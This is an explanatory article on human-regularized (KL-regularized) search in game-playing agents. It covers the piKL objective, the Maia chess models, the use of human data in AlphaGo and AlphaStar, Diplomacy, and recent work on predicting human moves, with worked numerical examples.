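# Human-regularized planning and search in game-playing agents

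## What is human-regularized planning, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Human-regularized planning is a way of building game-playing agents that look ahead for strong moves but are penalized for departing from a model of how people play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues set out the method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) and tested it in chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. Much of the later work concerns Diplomacy, where players have to form alliances with their opponents.

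The method responds to a weakness in each of the two usual ways of training an agent. One way is to train a program on recorded human games until it predicts what a person would do. The program then makes recognizably human moves, but in games that demand long calculation it tends to play worse than the strong players it copies. The Maia models, a series of chess programs trained on games from the online server Lichess, are an example. According to Jacob and colleagues, the strongest Maia model learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play clearly below that group's average, except in the very fastest games. This shortfall appears as the imitated players get stronger. The weakest Maia models seem to outplay the beginners they imitate, probably because a model that picks the most common move avoids mistakes peculiar to individual players.

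The alternative is to let a program play against itself and search at every move. This produced superhuman play in chess and Go, but the play is often strange to people. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes today's chess engines as decisively superhuman but still opaque even to experts. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) finds the field still split between search-based engines, which model people poorly, and imitation models, which lose accuracy at elite level. In chess, an unfamiliar style mostly bothers people who want to learn from the machine, but it does more harm where an agent must coordinate with people. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the custom of human drivers even if practicing with copies of itself would have led it to a different solution.

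### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In some opening position, a chess policy might give 60% to a knight move, 30% to a pawn move and 10% to everything else. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the result a player can expect from a position. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value for a player who is a rook ahead might be 0.95. Both are learned in training, before the game begins. *Search*, or planning, happens during the game, when the program is choosing a move. The program considers the knight move, follows some likely replies, uses the value function to evaluate the positions it reaches, and does the same for the pawn move.

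An *imitation policy* is trained to predict what humans did in recorded games, a method also called behavioral cloning. If 70 of 100 players castled in a position, a good imitation policy gives castling a probability of about 0.7. In *self-play*, an agent learns from games against copies of itself. It may begin with random moves and, over millions of games, shift toward the moves that won.

Two further terms come from game theory and can be explained with rock-paper-scissors. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against given policies of the other players. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each throw with probability one third. Always playing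 paper beats the opponent above on average but loses badly to anyone who notices the pattern, so a best response is reliable only if the model of the opponent is accurate.

Many games have more than one equilibrium. For example, everyone can drive on the left, or everyone can drive on the right. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners all use the same one. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case: agents that developed a way of communicating purely through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. The same problem occurs without language. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that when one Hanabi player was a policy trained with no pull toward human play, the pair scored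 worse the more strongly the other player's training had pulled it toward human play.

The usual measure of human likeness is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of positions in which the policy's most probable action is the one the human played. The largest Maia-3 model of Monroe and colleagues reaches 57.1% on a test set of 884,049 chess positions that excludes opening moves and positions reached under time pressure. The score depends a good deal on what counts as one action. The imitation policy for Diplomacy in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) predicted 61.3% of the orders to single units when it could see the human's preceding orders for the same turn. It got a player's complete set of orders right 23.5% of the time. Top-1 accuracy also ignores everything about a policy except its most probable action.

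### The objective and its solution

The planner needs a fixed point of reference, the *anchor policy*, written τ. Here it is a human imitation policy. The planner also needs a measure of how far its own policy π has moved from τ, and for this the method uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

KL(π‖τ) is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under π to its probability under τ. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(π‖τ) and KL(τ‖π) generally differ.

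Let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a, as search estimates it. The planner then looks for the policy that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term is expected reward, and the second is the penalty, weighted by λ (lambda). The larger λ is, the more expected reward the agent will give up to stay near the anchor.

For a single decision with known Q, no trial and error is necessary, because the best policy has a formula:

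π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule in this form for Hanabi. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states it as a well-known result, with η in place of 1/λ, and notes that the solution is unique.

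The proof is short, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives a version of it. If Z is the total and π\* is the resulting policy, the formula rearranges to Q(a) = λ · log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the τ terms and leaves λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π\*.

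In an example with three actions, humans choose them with probabilities τ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and search estimates their expected rewards as Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The third action has the highest estimated reward, but humans rarely choose it.

| λ | Policy π | Expected reward | KL from τ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no departure allowed (π = τ) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.26, 0.06) | 0.25 | 0.003 |
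| 0.1 | (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.50 | 3.00 |

At λ = 1 the planner's policy stays close to the anchor. At λ = 0.1 the third action, which humans rarely play, becomes the most likely one, though the two human favorites still share more than half of the probability. The penalty for this mixture is 0.1 × 0.68, or about 0.07, which leaves a net value of 0.29. That is higher than the 0.24 from staying at the anchor and the 0.20 from always playing the third action (0.5 less a penalty of 0.30). At λ = 0.01 the penalty is so small that nearly all the probability goes to the third action.

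Raising an action's expected reward by λ multiplies its weight by e, about 2.7. In the example, the first action starts with 14 times the weight of the third, but its expected reward is 0.3 lower, so the third overtakes it once λ falls below about 0.11.

λ therefore has the same units as the reward, so its values cannot be compared directly between games. In Diplomacy, where a whole game is worth at most 1, Bakhtin and colleagues use values between 0.0001 and 0.1 for most of the game. Hu and colleagues use values from 1 to 10 to model human players in Hanabi, where scores run into the twenties.

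A small λ also makes the agent rely more on its own estimates. Suppose search overrates an action by 0.05. The error multiplies that action's odds by about 1.6 at λ = 0.1 and by about 148 at λ = 0.01. The anchor therefore gives some protection against a bad value function, even when human-like play is not a goal.

When two actions have equal expected reward, the exponential factors cancel and the planner chooses between them in the same proportions as humans do, whatever the value of λ. This is the main reason the method is attractive for coordination. If two conventions work equally well and 95% of people use the first, the agent also uses it 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues include a weak version of the penalty in one stage of their training to settle choices between actions with nearly equal expected returns.

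The formula also prevents the planner from ever choosing an action to which the anchor gives zero probability. If τ(a) = 0, the product is zero however large Q(a) is. If the anchor in the example were (0.70, 0.30, 0), the third action's probability would stay at zero even if its reward rose from 0.5 to 500. Ji and colleagues express this in terms of the penalty, noting that any policy that used such an action would have an infinite KL divergence from the anchor.

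A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a planner can still exclude actions by shortening its list of candidates. In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, the search considered only up to 30 actions per player, sampled from the most likely actions under the imitation policy. A strong move that no human would think of may therefore never be evaluated. Conversely, any action with a nonzero human probability keeps some weight at every positive λ. This includes blunders, although a small λ makes their weight negligible.

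### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each in charge of a European power at the start of the twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a *supply center*. Each player begins with three or four centers and the same number of units (armies or fleets). A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

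Each game year has a spring and a fall turn for movement, and a winter adjustment in which captured centers change hands. Players with more centers than units may then build new units, and those with fewer must disband some. In a movement turn, each unit receives one order, which can be to hold its province, move to a neighboring one, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, convoy an army across water.

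All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support from another unit to dislodge a lone defender. Paquette and colleagues give the example of an army in Marseille that supports an army moving from Paris to Burgundy. The supporting unit must be able to reach Burgundy itself, and its support fails if another unit attacks it. The two armies can belong to different players. A German army in Munich, which also borders Burgundy, could support the French move, or it could break a promise of support and move into Burgundy itself.

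The players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so each must choose without knowing what the other six have chosen. Because a predictable player is easy to exploit, good play may require some randomness. The single-decision formula is also not enough by itself, because Q(a) depends on the other six players' policies. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for this situation, piKL, computes all the players' policies together. Work on the game still builds on piKL; for example, *DipLLM* (2025) does so with a fine-tuned language model.

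The number of options is another obstacle. An *action* in this literature means a full set of orders for all of a player's units, and each unit has 26 valid orders on average. A player with ten units therefore has about 10¹⁴ possible actions, far too many for a program to list.

In *full-press* Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and privately between turns, but their promises are not binding. *No-press* Diplomacy allows no messages, so players communicate only through their orders. They can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or declare war by massing units on a border. Cooperation is useful in both versions, even though the players compete for a fixed total, because two players can gain at the expense of a third.

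Many games have no outright winner, because the other players often combine to stop whoever pulls ahead. About 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in a draw. Most of the research scores draws by *sum of squares*, in which a player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. This gives the leader a larger share of the score than of the centers. If a game stops at 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the squares add up to 238, and the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, while holding 29% of the centers.

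The seven players' scores in a game of Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so an agent exactly as good as the others will average one seventh, or about 14.3%. This is the par score. A score of 25% is well above par, though it would be low in a two-player game. How much a score means depends on whether the other six players were copies of a weak program, a mixed pool of agents, or people.

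## What was human data for in AlphaGo and AlphaStar?

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, both learned from records of human games. DeepMind used the records to make the agents stronger and did not require them to play like people. AlphaStar's training included a KL penalty toward a human imitation policy, but this penalty had a different purpose from Jacob and colleagues' penalty and acted at a different stage.

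### AlphaGo

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. A value function lets the program evaluate a position without playing every line to the end, and a policy narrows the search to a few promising moves. AlphaGo learned this policy from human games.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) trained an imitation policy on 28.4 million positions from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. The most accurate version predicted the human move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. The paper then copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights toward moves from games it won. After a day of this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation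 policy.

AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. Training on human games had worked badly because the network memorized their results, and its error was about twice as high on new games as on those it had seen.

AlphaGo combines the networks in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree down to a position at its edge. The program evaluates that position and updates the average value of every move along the path. At each position s on the way down, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

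Q(s,a) + c_puct · τ(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, called the move's *visit count*. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from s. τ(s,a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives the move. A policy used this way is called a *prior*, a first guess that later evidence can override. The constant c_puct, which AlphaGo set to 5, scales the bonus. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

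Suppose the three actions from the earlier example are moves A, B and C, with human probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Each visit to A returns a value of 0.2, each visit to B returns 0.3 and each visit to C returns 0.5. Unvisited moves have Q = 0, and c_puct is 1. All the scores are zero before the first visit, so we break the tie by visiting A, the most likely human move. A's score is then 0.2 + 0.70 × √1 / 2 = 0.55.

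| Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | A |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.11 | B |
| 30, 26, 0 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.374 | C |
| 30, 26, 1 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.689 | C |

Each visit to A shrinks A's bonus and slightly raises the bonuses of B and C. Because humans rarely play C, the search does not reach it until the 57th visit. Once the search has evaluated C, it visits only C for some time. C gets 44 of the first 100 visits and about 89% of the first 1,000. With c_puct at 5, the prior's influence fades more slowly, and C gets about 47% of the first 1,000.

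The prior made a large difference to AlphaGo's strength. Silver and colleagues measured it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning. The full single-machine program rated 2,890. It rated 2,077 with a simpler policy based on local stone patterns as the prior. The imitation policy without search rated 1,517.

In AlphaGo, the stronger self-play network made a worse prior than the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues conjecture that humans choose among a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Their conjecture shows that they wanted human data to provide a good list of candidate moves.

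AlphaGo's developers chose a network that was less accurate at predicting human moves because it made the program stronger. A network that predicted 57.0% of human moves won 69% of its games against the chosen network, which predicted 55.4%, when both played without search. With search, the more accurate network won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long. The program that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 used the faster network.

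### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind then removed the human games from training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data may cap a system's performance.

AlphaGo Zero keeps the selection rule but starts with random weights in the network that supplies both the prior and the value function. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities toward the share of visits each move received in the search, and its value estimates toward the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger. The prior is therefore learned from the program's own earlier searches.

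For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. They tested both kinds of network on how often they predicted the moves of professional players:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy on professional games |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% |

The self-play program overtook the player built on the human-trained network within 24 hours, even though it was worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Its games also suggest this. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences but later favored variations that professionals had not known. It also learned to read ladders late in training, whereas human beginners study these long capturing sequences early.

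Even a program trained without human games chose the professional's move about half the time. Strong players often agree on the best move, however they learned the game. A program trained to imitate humans can therefore have a top-1 accuracy only three to five percentage points higher than that of a much stronger program with a different style of play.

The researchers also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games. But in their table, the self-play network of the same size predicted the winners more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

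The larger AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master, whose training had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. The match does not isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used handcrafted input features and quick simulated playouts, which Zero did not. The comparison of the two networks of the same design is better evidence. It shows that Go programs can reach superhuman strength without human games, and that a program trained only on human games falls well short.

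### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only what their own units can see. AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), does not use search, so human data could help only during training.

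The main worry in AlphaStar was exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Random experiments will almost never produce the long, exact sequence of actions needed to use aircraft well. An agent that learns only from its own games may therefore never find the strategy, although human players know it well.

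AlphaStar began as three imitation policies, one for each StarCraft II race, trained on 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22%. DeepMind then refined these policies on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players on average.

Reinforcement learning then started from the imitation policies' weights. Throughout this stage, the training loss combined terms for winning with a KL penalty that kept the agent's action probabilities from drifting freely away from the imitation policy's.

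Third, human games supplied summaries of players' strategies, each of which Vinyals and colleagues call a statistic z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units that a player constructed, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in the game. In part of the training, the agent received a z from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. One reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's, and another on how many entries differed between the two lists of units and upgrades. This made the agent practice strategies that it might otherwise have dropped before learning to play them well.

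The agents trained in a *league*, a growing pool of current and earlier agents that played one another. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started with only agents trained by supervised learning on human games. Some members were meant to find weaknesses in the others, and the researchers periodically reset these to the imitation policy's weights so that they would try something new.

To find out how much each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained reduced versions of AlphaStar and rated them on an Elo scale of their own:

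| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent rates 418 and its "elite" one 603. The version without human data was weaker than the very easy opponent. Training the imitation policy further with winning as the only goal raised its rating by 84 points. Adding the KL penalty, which keeps the agent near the imitation policy, raised it by another 380, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on that penalty.

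These experiments covered one map and one pairing of races, with much less training than the full system received. The test opponents were also trained on human data, some of them with a fixed z, which may have put the agent without such data at a disadvantage. The results show that human data was very valuable with this method and amount of training, but they do not prove that pure self-play cannot master StarCraft.

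Vinyals and colleagues say they used the human data to aid exploration and preserve strategic diversity. They also mention robustness against strategies that humans are likely to play. An agent can be robust against human strategies without playing like a human, and the ratings in the table measure only strength.

AlphaStar's interface allowed it to select units anywhere on the map and to aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. The researchers report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit this humanlike side effect to the human data. They base this on the impression of a professional player on the team rather than a measurement.

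The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official game server. In those games they received no z and chose their own strategies.

### Four ways to use human data

An agent can start by learning from human data, as AlphaGo's self-play network and AlphaStar did. If later training rewards only winning, nothing keeps the agent close to human play, and it can lose any human habit that does not help against its training opponents. In Diplomacy, this drift makes an agent much worse at playing with people.

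When human data is used as a search prior, it still influences play during the game, but its influence fades as visits accumulate. In the example above, C had no visits after 56 simulations and 89% of visits after 1,000, although the human probabilities and move values never changed. The length of the search therefore affects how humanlike the program is. With a fixed number of visits, the prior keeps the program near human play, and Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of tree search as an approximate form of KL-regularized optimization.

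A training penalty like AlphaStar's shapes the policy that the network learns. Once training ends, the network plays without the imitation policy, so nothing checks its choices against what a human would do. A designer who wants a more humanlike agent has to retrain it with a larger penalty.

A penalty applied during play affects each choice directly. Longer search improves the planner's estimates of Q, but the penalty still applies. In the example with λ = 0.1, C stays at 42% however many more simulations the program runs. The designer can change λ without retraining the networks. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for Diplomacy works this way and allows a different λ for each player.

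## Can search predict human moves in chess and Go better than imitation alone?

People look ahead when they play chess, but the first large test found that search made predictions of their moves worse. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported this result for the Maia models, which it introduced. A year later, Jacob and colleagues added search to three of the Maia networks, and the predictions improved. One likely reason is that their search stayed closer to the human policy.

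### Maia and the chess engines

Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band, leaving out the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They gave the same test to two engines: Stockfish, a traditional search program, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero.

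Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the human moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. The Maia networks matched 46% to 53%, and each did best on players close to the rating band it was trained on.

Chess sites often limit how deeply Stockfish searches so that ordinary players have a chance against it, but weakening the engine this way did not make it more humanlike. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including players far weaker than the engine.

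McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried Maia with a short tree search of 10 simulations per move. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running more simulations made no difference, so they let the network predict moves without search.

### Tree search as a KL penalty

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that a search with AlphaGo's selection rule (average value plus a bonus based on the prior) distributes its visits so as to approximately maximize

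Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π), with λ = c_puct · √n / (k + n)

Here π(a) is the share of visits that go to move a, τ is the prior, n is the total number of visits and k is the number of legal moves.

Adding one visit to every move's count keeps every visit share above zero and gives π(a) = (N(a) + 1) / (k + n). The selection rule's score for a move then equals Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a). This is also the rate at which the objective rises as π(a) increases, with Q(a) coming from the reward term and λ · τ(a)/π(a) from the penalty term. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where a little more probability would raise the objective most, and the visit shares move toward the values that maximize it.

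The exact maximum is π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π stayed fixed during the search, each move's visit share would end up within (k − 1)/(k + n) of π(a).

The KL divergence here is the reverse of the one in piKL. KL(τ‖π) is an average over the moves that humans play, so it penalizes the planner for giving any of them too little probability, and poor but popular moves lose probability more slowly than in piKL. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, piKL's exponential formula gives the human favorite A almost no probability at λ = 0.01, while the tree-search formula still gives it about 2%. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their applications.

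Jacob and colleagues' main text appears to contain two errors in its statement of Grill and colleagues' result. It puts a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the planner for moving away from human play. The objective would then have no maximum, because KL(τ‖π) becomes infinite when π gives zero probability to a move that humans play. In the main text, λ also grows with the square root of the number of visits, but in Grill and colleagues' formula it shrinks as visits increase. The appendix repeats the plus sign but gives a formula in which λ shrinks.

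The appendix sets k to zero, because a Go position can have 362 legal moves and an extra visit for each would swamp a search of 50 visits. The formula then simplifies to λ = c_puct / √n. With c_puct at 2, the exact solution for the three example moves is:

| Visits | λ | A (human favorite) | B | C (best value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 53.5% | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 6.6% | 3.5% | 89.9% |

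A search that is 100 times longer has an anchor one tenth as strong. The designer would have to raise c_puct from 2 to 20 to keep the anchor equally strong.

The approximation is more accurate for longer searches. With c_puct at 1, the formula predicts that C will get 89% of 1,000 visits, which agrees with the simulation in the previous section. For 100 visits it predicts 65%, but C got only 44%. The formula assumes that the value of C is known from the start, but C was not tried until the search's 57th visit.

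### The experiments of Jacob and colleagues

In chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia networks for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. In Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. Each network supplied both the prior and the value function, so the search evaluated positions using what the network had learned from human games, not a superhuman engine.

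They ran 50 simulations per move and varied c_puct. The next table gives the top-1 accuracy of each network with and without search. The last two columns give the results of about 1,000 games per setting between the searching agent and the network alone, counting a draw as half a win. The chess games used Maia1900.

| c_puct | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go network | Wins in chess | Wins in Go |
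|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

At c_puct = 2, search raised Maia1900's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the Go network's by 0.7. These gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. The gains in strength are much larger, since winning 88% of games corresponds to a lead of roughly 350 Elo points.

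Lowering c_puct to 2 makes the agent both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Lowering it further makes the agent stronger still, but its predictions become less accurate. At c_puct = 1, it wins more than 90% of its games and is still more accurate than Maia1900 or the Go network alone. At 0.5, every network is less accurate with search than without it.

In these games, both sides sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, so the network without search sometimes played an unlikely blunder. The researchers repeated the matches with a setting that shifted both sides further toward their most likely moves. At c_puct = 2, the win rates barely changed, at 86.1% in chess and 85.3% in Go. At c_puct = 10, they fell to about 63%. Rare blunders by the network without search therefore seem to explain a good part of the advantage at c_puct = 10, where the search stays very close to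 the prior, but little of it at c_puct = 2.

Jacob and colleagues did not test the agents' strength against people. They argue that a well-tuned agent would come closer to the level of 1900-rated players, since Maia1900 falls hundreds of points short of it. This is plausible, but an agent's lead over the network alone may overstate its improvement against humans, because the search starts from that same network and may be especially good at exploiting its mistakes.

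### The whole distribution of moves

Jacob and colleagues also measured *cross-entropy*, the average of −log π(a) over the moves people played. It is lower when the policy gives those moves more probability. Visit shares cannot serve as the policy here because a short search may never visit the human's move, and a probability of zero would make the score infinite. The researchers instead calculated the exact policy from the search's value estimates, using Grill and colleagues' formula.

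Search also improved cross-entropy at some values of c_puct. In chess, Maia1900's cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c_puct = 2. In Go, it fell from 1.388 to 1.359 at c_puct = 5. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the human's move therefore rose from 23.7% to 24.2% in chess and from 25.0% to 25.7% in Go. At c_puct = 0.5, cross-entropy was worse than without search in both games.

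### Stronger players and slower games

Search improved predictions more for stronger players. The best setting added 0.2 points of accuracy for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. Search also helped more when a Maia network predicted the moves of players stronger than those it was trained on.

Longer time limits had a similar effect. With Maia1900, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. The second figure comes from fewer games and has a standard error of roughly half a point, but the trend holds across most of the time limits.

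Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan more deeply and that people plan more when they have time. The trend with time supports this explanation, because the players' ratings stay the same while the time changes. The trend with rating is harder to interpret. As Carlson notes, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Search might also help more at higher ratings because the networks fall further short of the players there, which leaves more errors to correct.

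Search without a human anchor does much worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The versions, which ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves, compared with 57.8% for the human-trained network. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained counterpart was only three to five points, so the gap varies a good deal between self-play programs.

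### Why had search made Maia worse?

Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier negative finding, from another 2020 study by the Maia team, to its search settings. That study ran tree search with the parameters of a standard chess engine. Engine developers choose those parameters for strength, so good evaluations can usually override the prior quickly. In the table, search hurts accuracy when c_puct is low, which is consistent with this explanation.

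But it may not explain the whole loss. With the weakest anchor in Jacob and colleagues' table, Maia1900 lost 0.8 points and Maia1100 lost 3.7, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported losses of 5 to 10 points. They also found that extra simulations made no difference, although a longer search at a fixed c_puct should move further from the prior.

Another possible cause is how a search values moves it has not yet tried. A chess position often has a few dozen legal moves, so a search of 10 simulations leaves most of them untried, and their assumed values strongly influence which moves it tries. Jacob and colleagues point out that some programs treat an untried move as a loss, while others use the running average for the position. Their search used the average value of the moves already tried.

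### Better imitation models

Since these experiments, imitation models have improved considerably. Tang, Jiao and colleagues combined the separate Maia networks into one in *Maia-2* (2024). The model takes the position and both players' rating categories as input, and changing the category changes the predicted moves without retraining. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how the model represents skill, lists 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

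Its successor, Maia-3, is Monroe and colleagues' model, which reached 57.1% accuracy without search. The best result with search on Maia1900 was 54.3%. The test sets differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but better imitation seems to have improved accuracy more than search did.

Newer models also use the clock. *Otter* (2026) describes a small network that takes the last 20 moves, the game format and the time remaining, and claims state-of-the-art accuracy. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a network given clock times beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points, so most of the advantage under time pressure comes from the clock. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had trained only on blitz games and without positions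 from time scrambles, but the new model was still ahead under Maia-3's own test rules.

These models could reduce the need for search, because a network that takes a player's available time as input can learn directly how people play when they have time to calculate.

### Allie and KataGo

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presents Allie, which searches longer when a human would think longer. According to Carlson, its network uses the moves so far to predict the human's next move, the time the human will spend on it and the result of the game. Allie then runs a tree search with a number of simulations proportional to the predicted time.

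When Allie predicts that a person will think four times as long about a move, it runs four times as many simulations. Under Grill and colleagues' formula, this halves λ, the strength of the anchor to the human policy. Allie therefore stays close to that policy on moves that people play quickly, and relies more on its evaluations on moves they think about for longer. This fits the finding that search helps more in slower games.

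In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a Go network trained on human games. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as a model of players of all ranks and periods. Users can request moves typical of a particular amateur rank or, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* (2024), of professionals in a chosen year as far back as 1800. KataGo's release notes compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warn that the predictions are less accurate for strong players, who calculate well.

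KataGo can also blend the human network into its own search, and one of the settings for this is named after piKL. This setup differs from the experiments of Jacob and colleagues mainly in where the value function comes from. KataGo learned its evaluations from self-play, so they may favor a move for reasons that no human player would see. Keeping the moves humanlike therefore depends more on the anchor to the human network.

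### Does search still add accuracy?

The most direct recent evidence comes from Carlson's Matilda, a program that uses Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities. A small additional network then adjusts those probabilities. It learned from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations, so Matilda does not use a KL penalty with a fixed λ.

To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained pairs of models on the same data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. He did the same in Go with KataGo's human-trained network and KataGo's search. The table shows how much the evaluations reduced cross-entropy:

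| Players | Reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Chess, rated 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, rated 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, rated 3000 and above | 9.6% |
| Go, amateurs of 5–6 dan | −0.12% |
| Go, amateurs of 7 dan and above | 0.04% |
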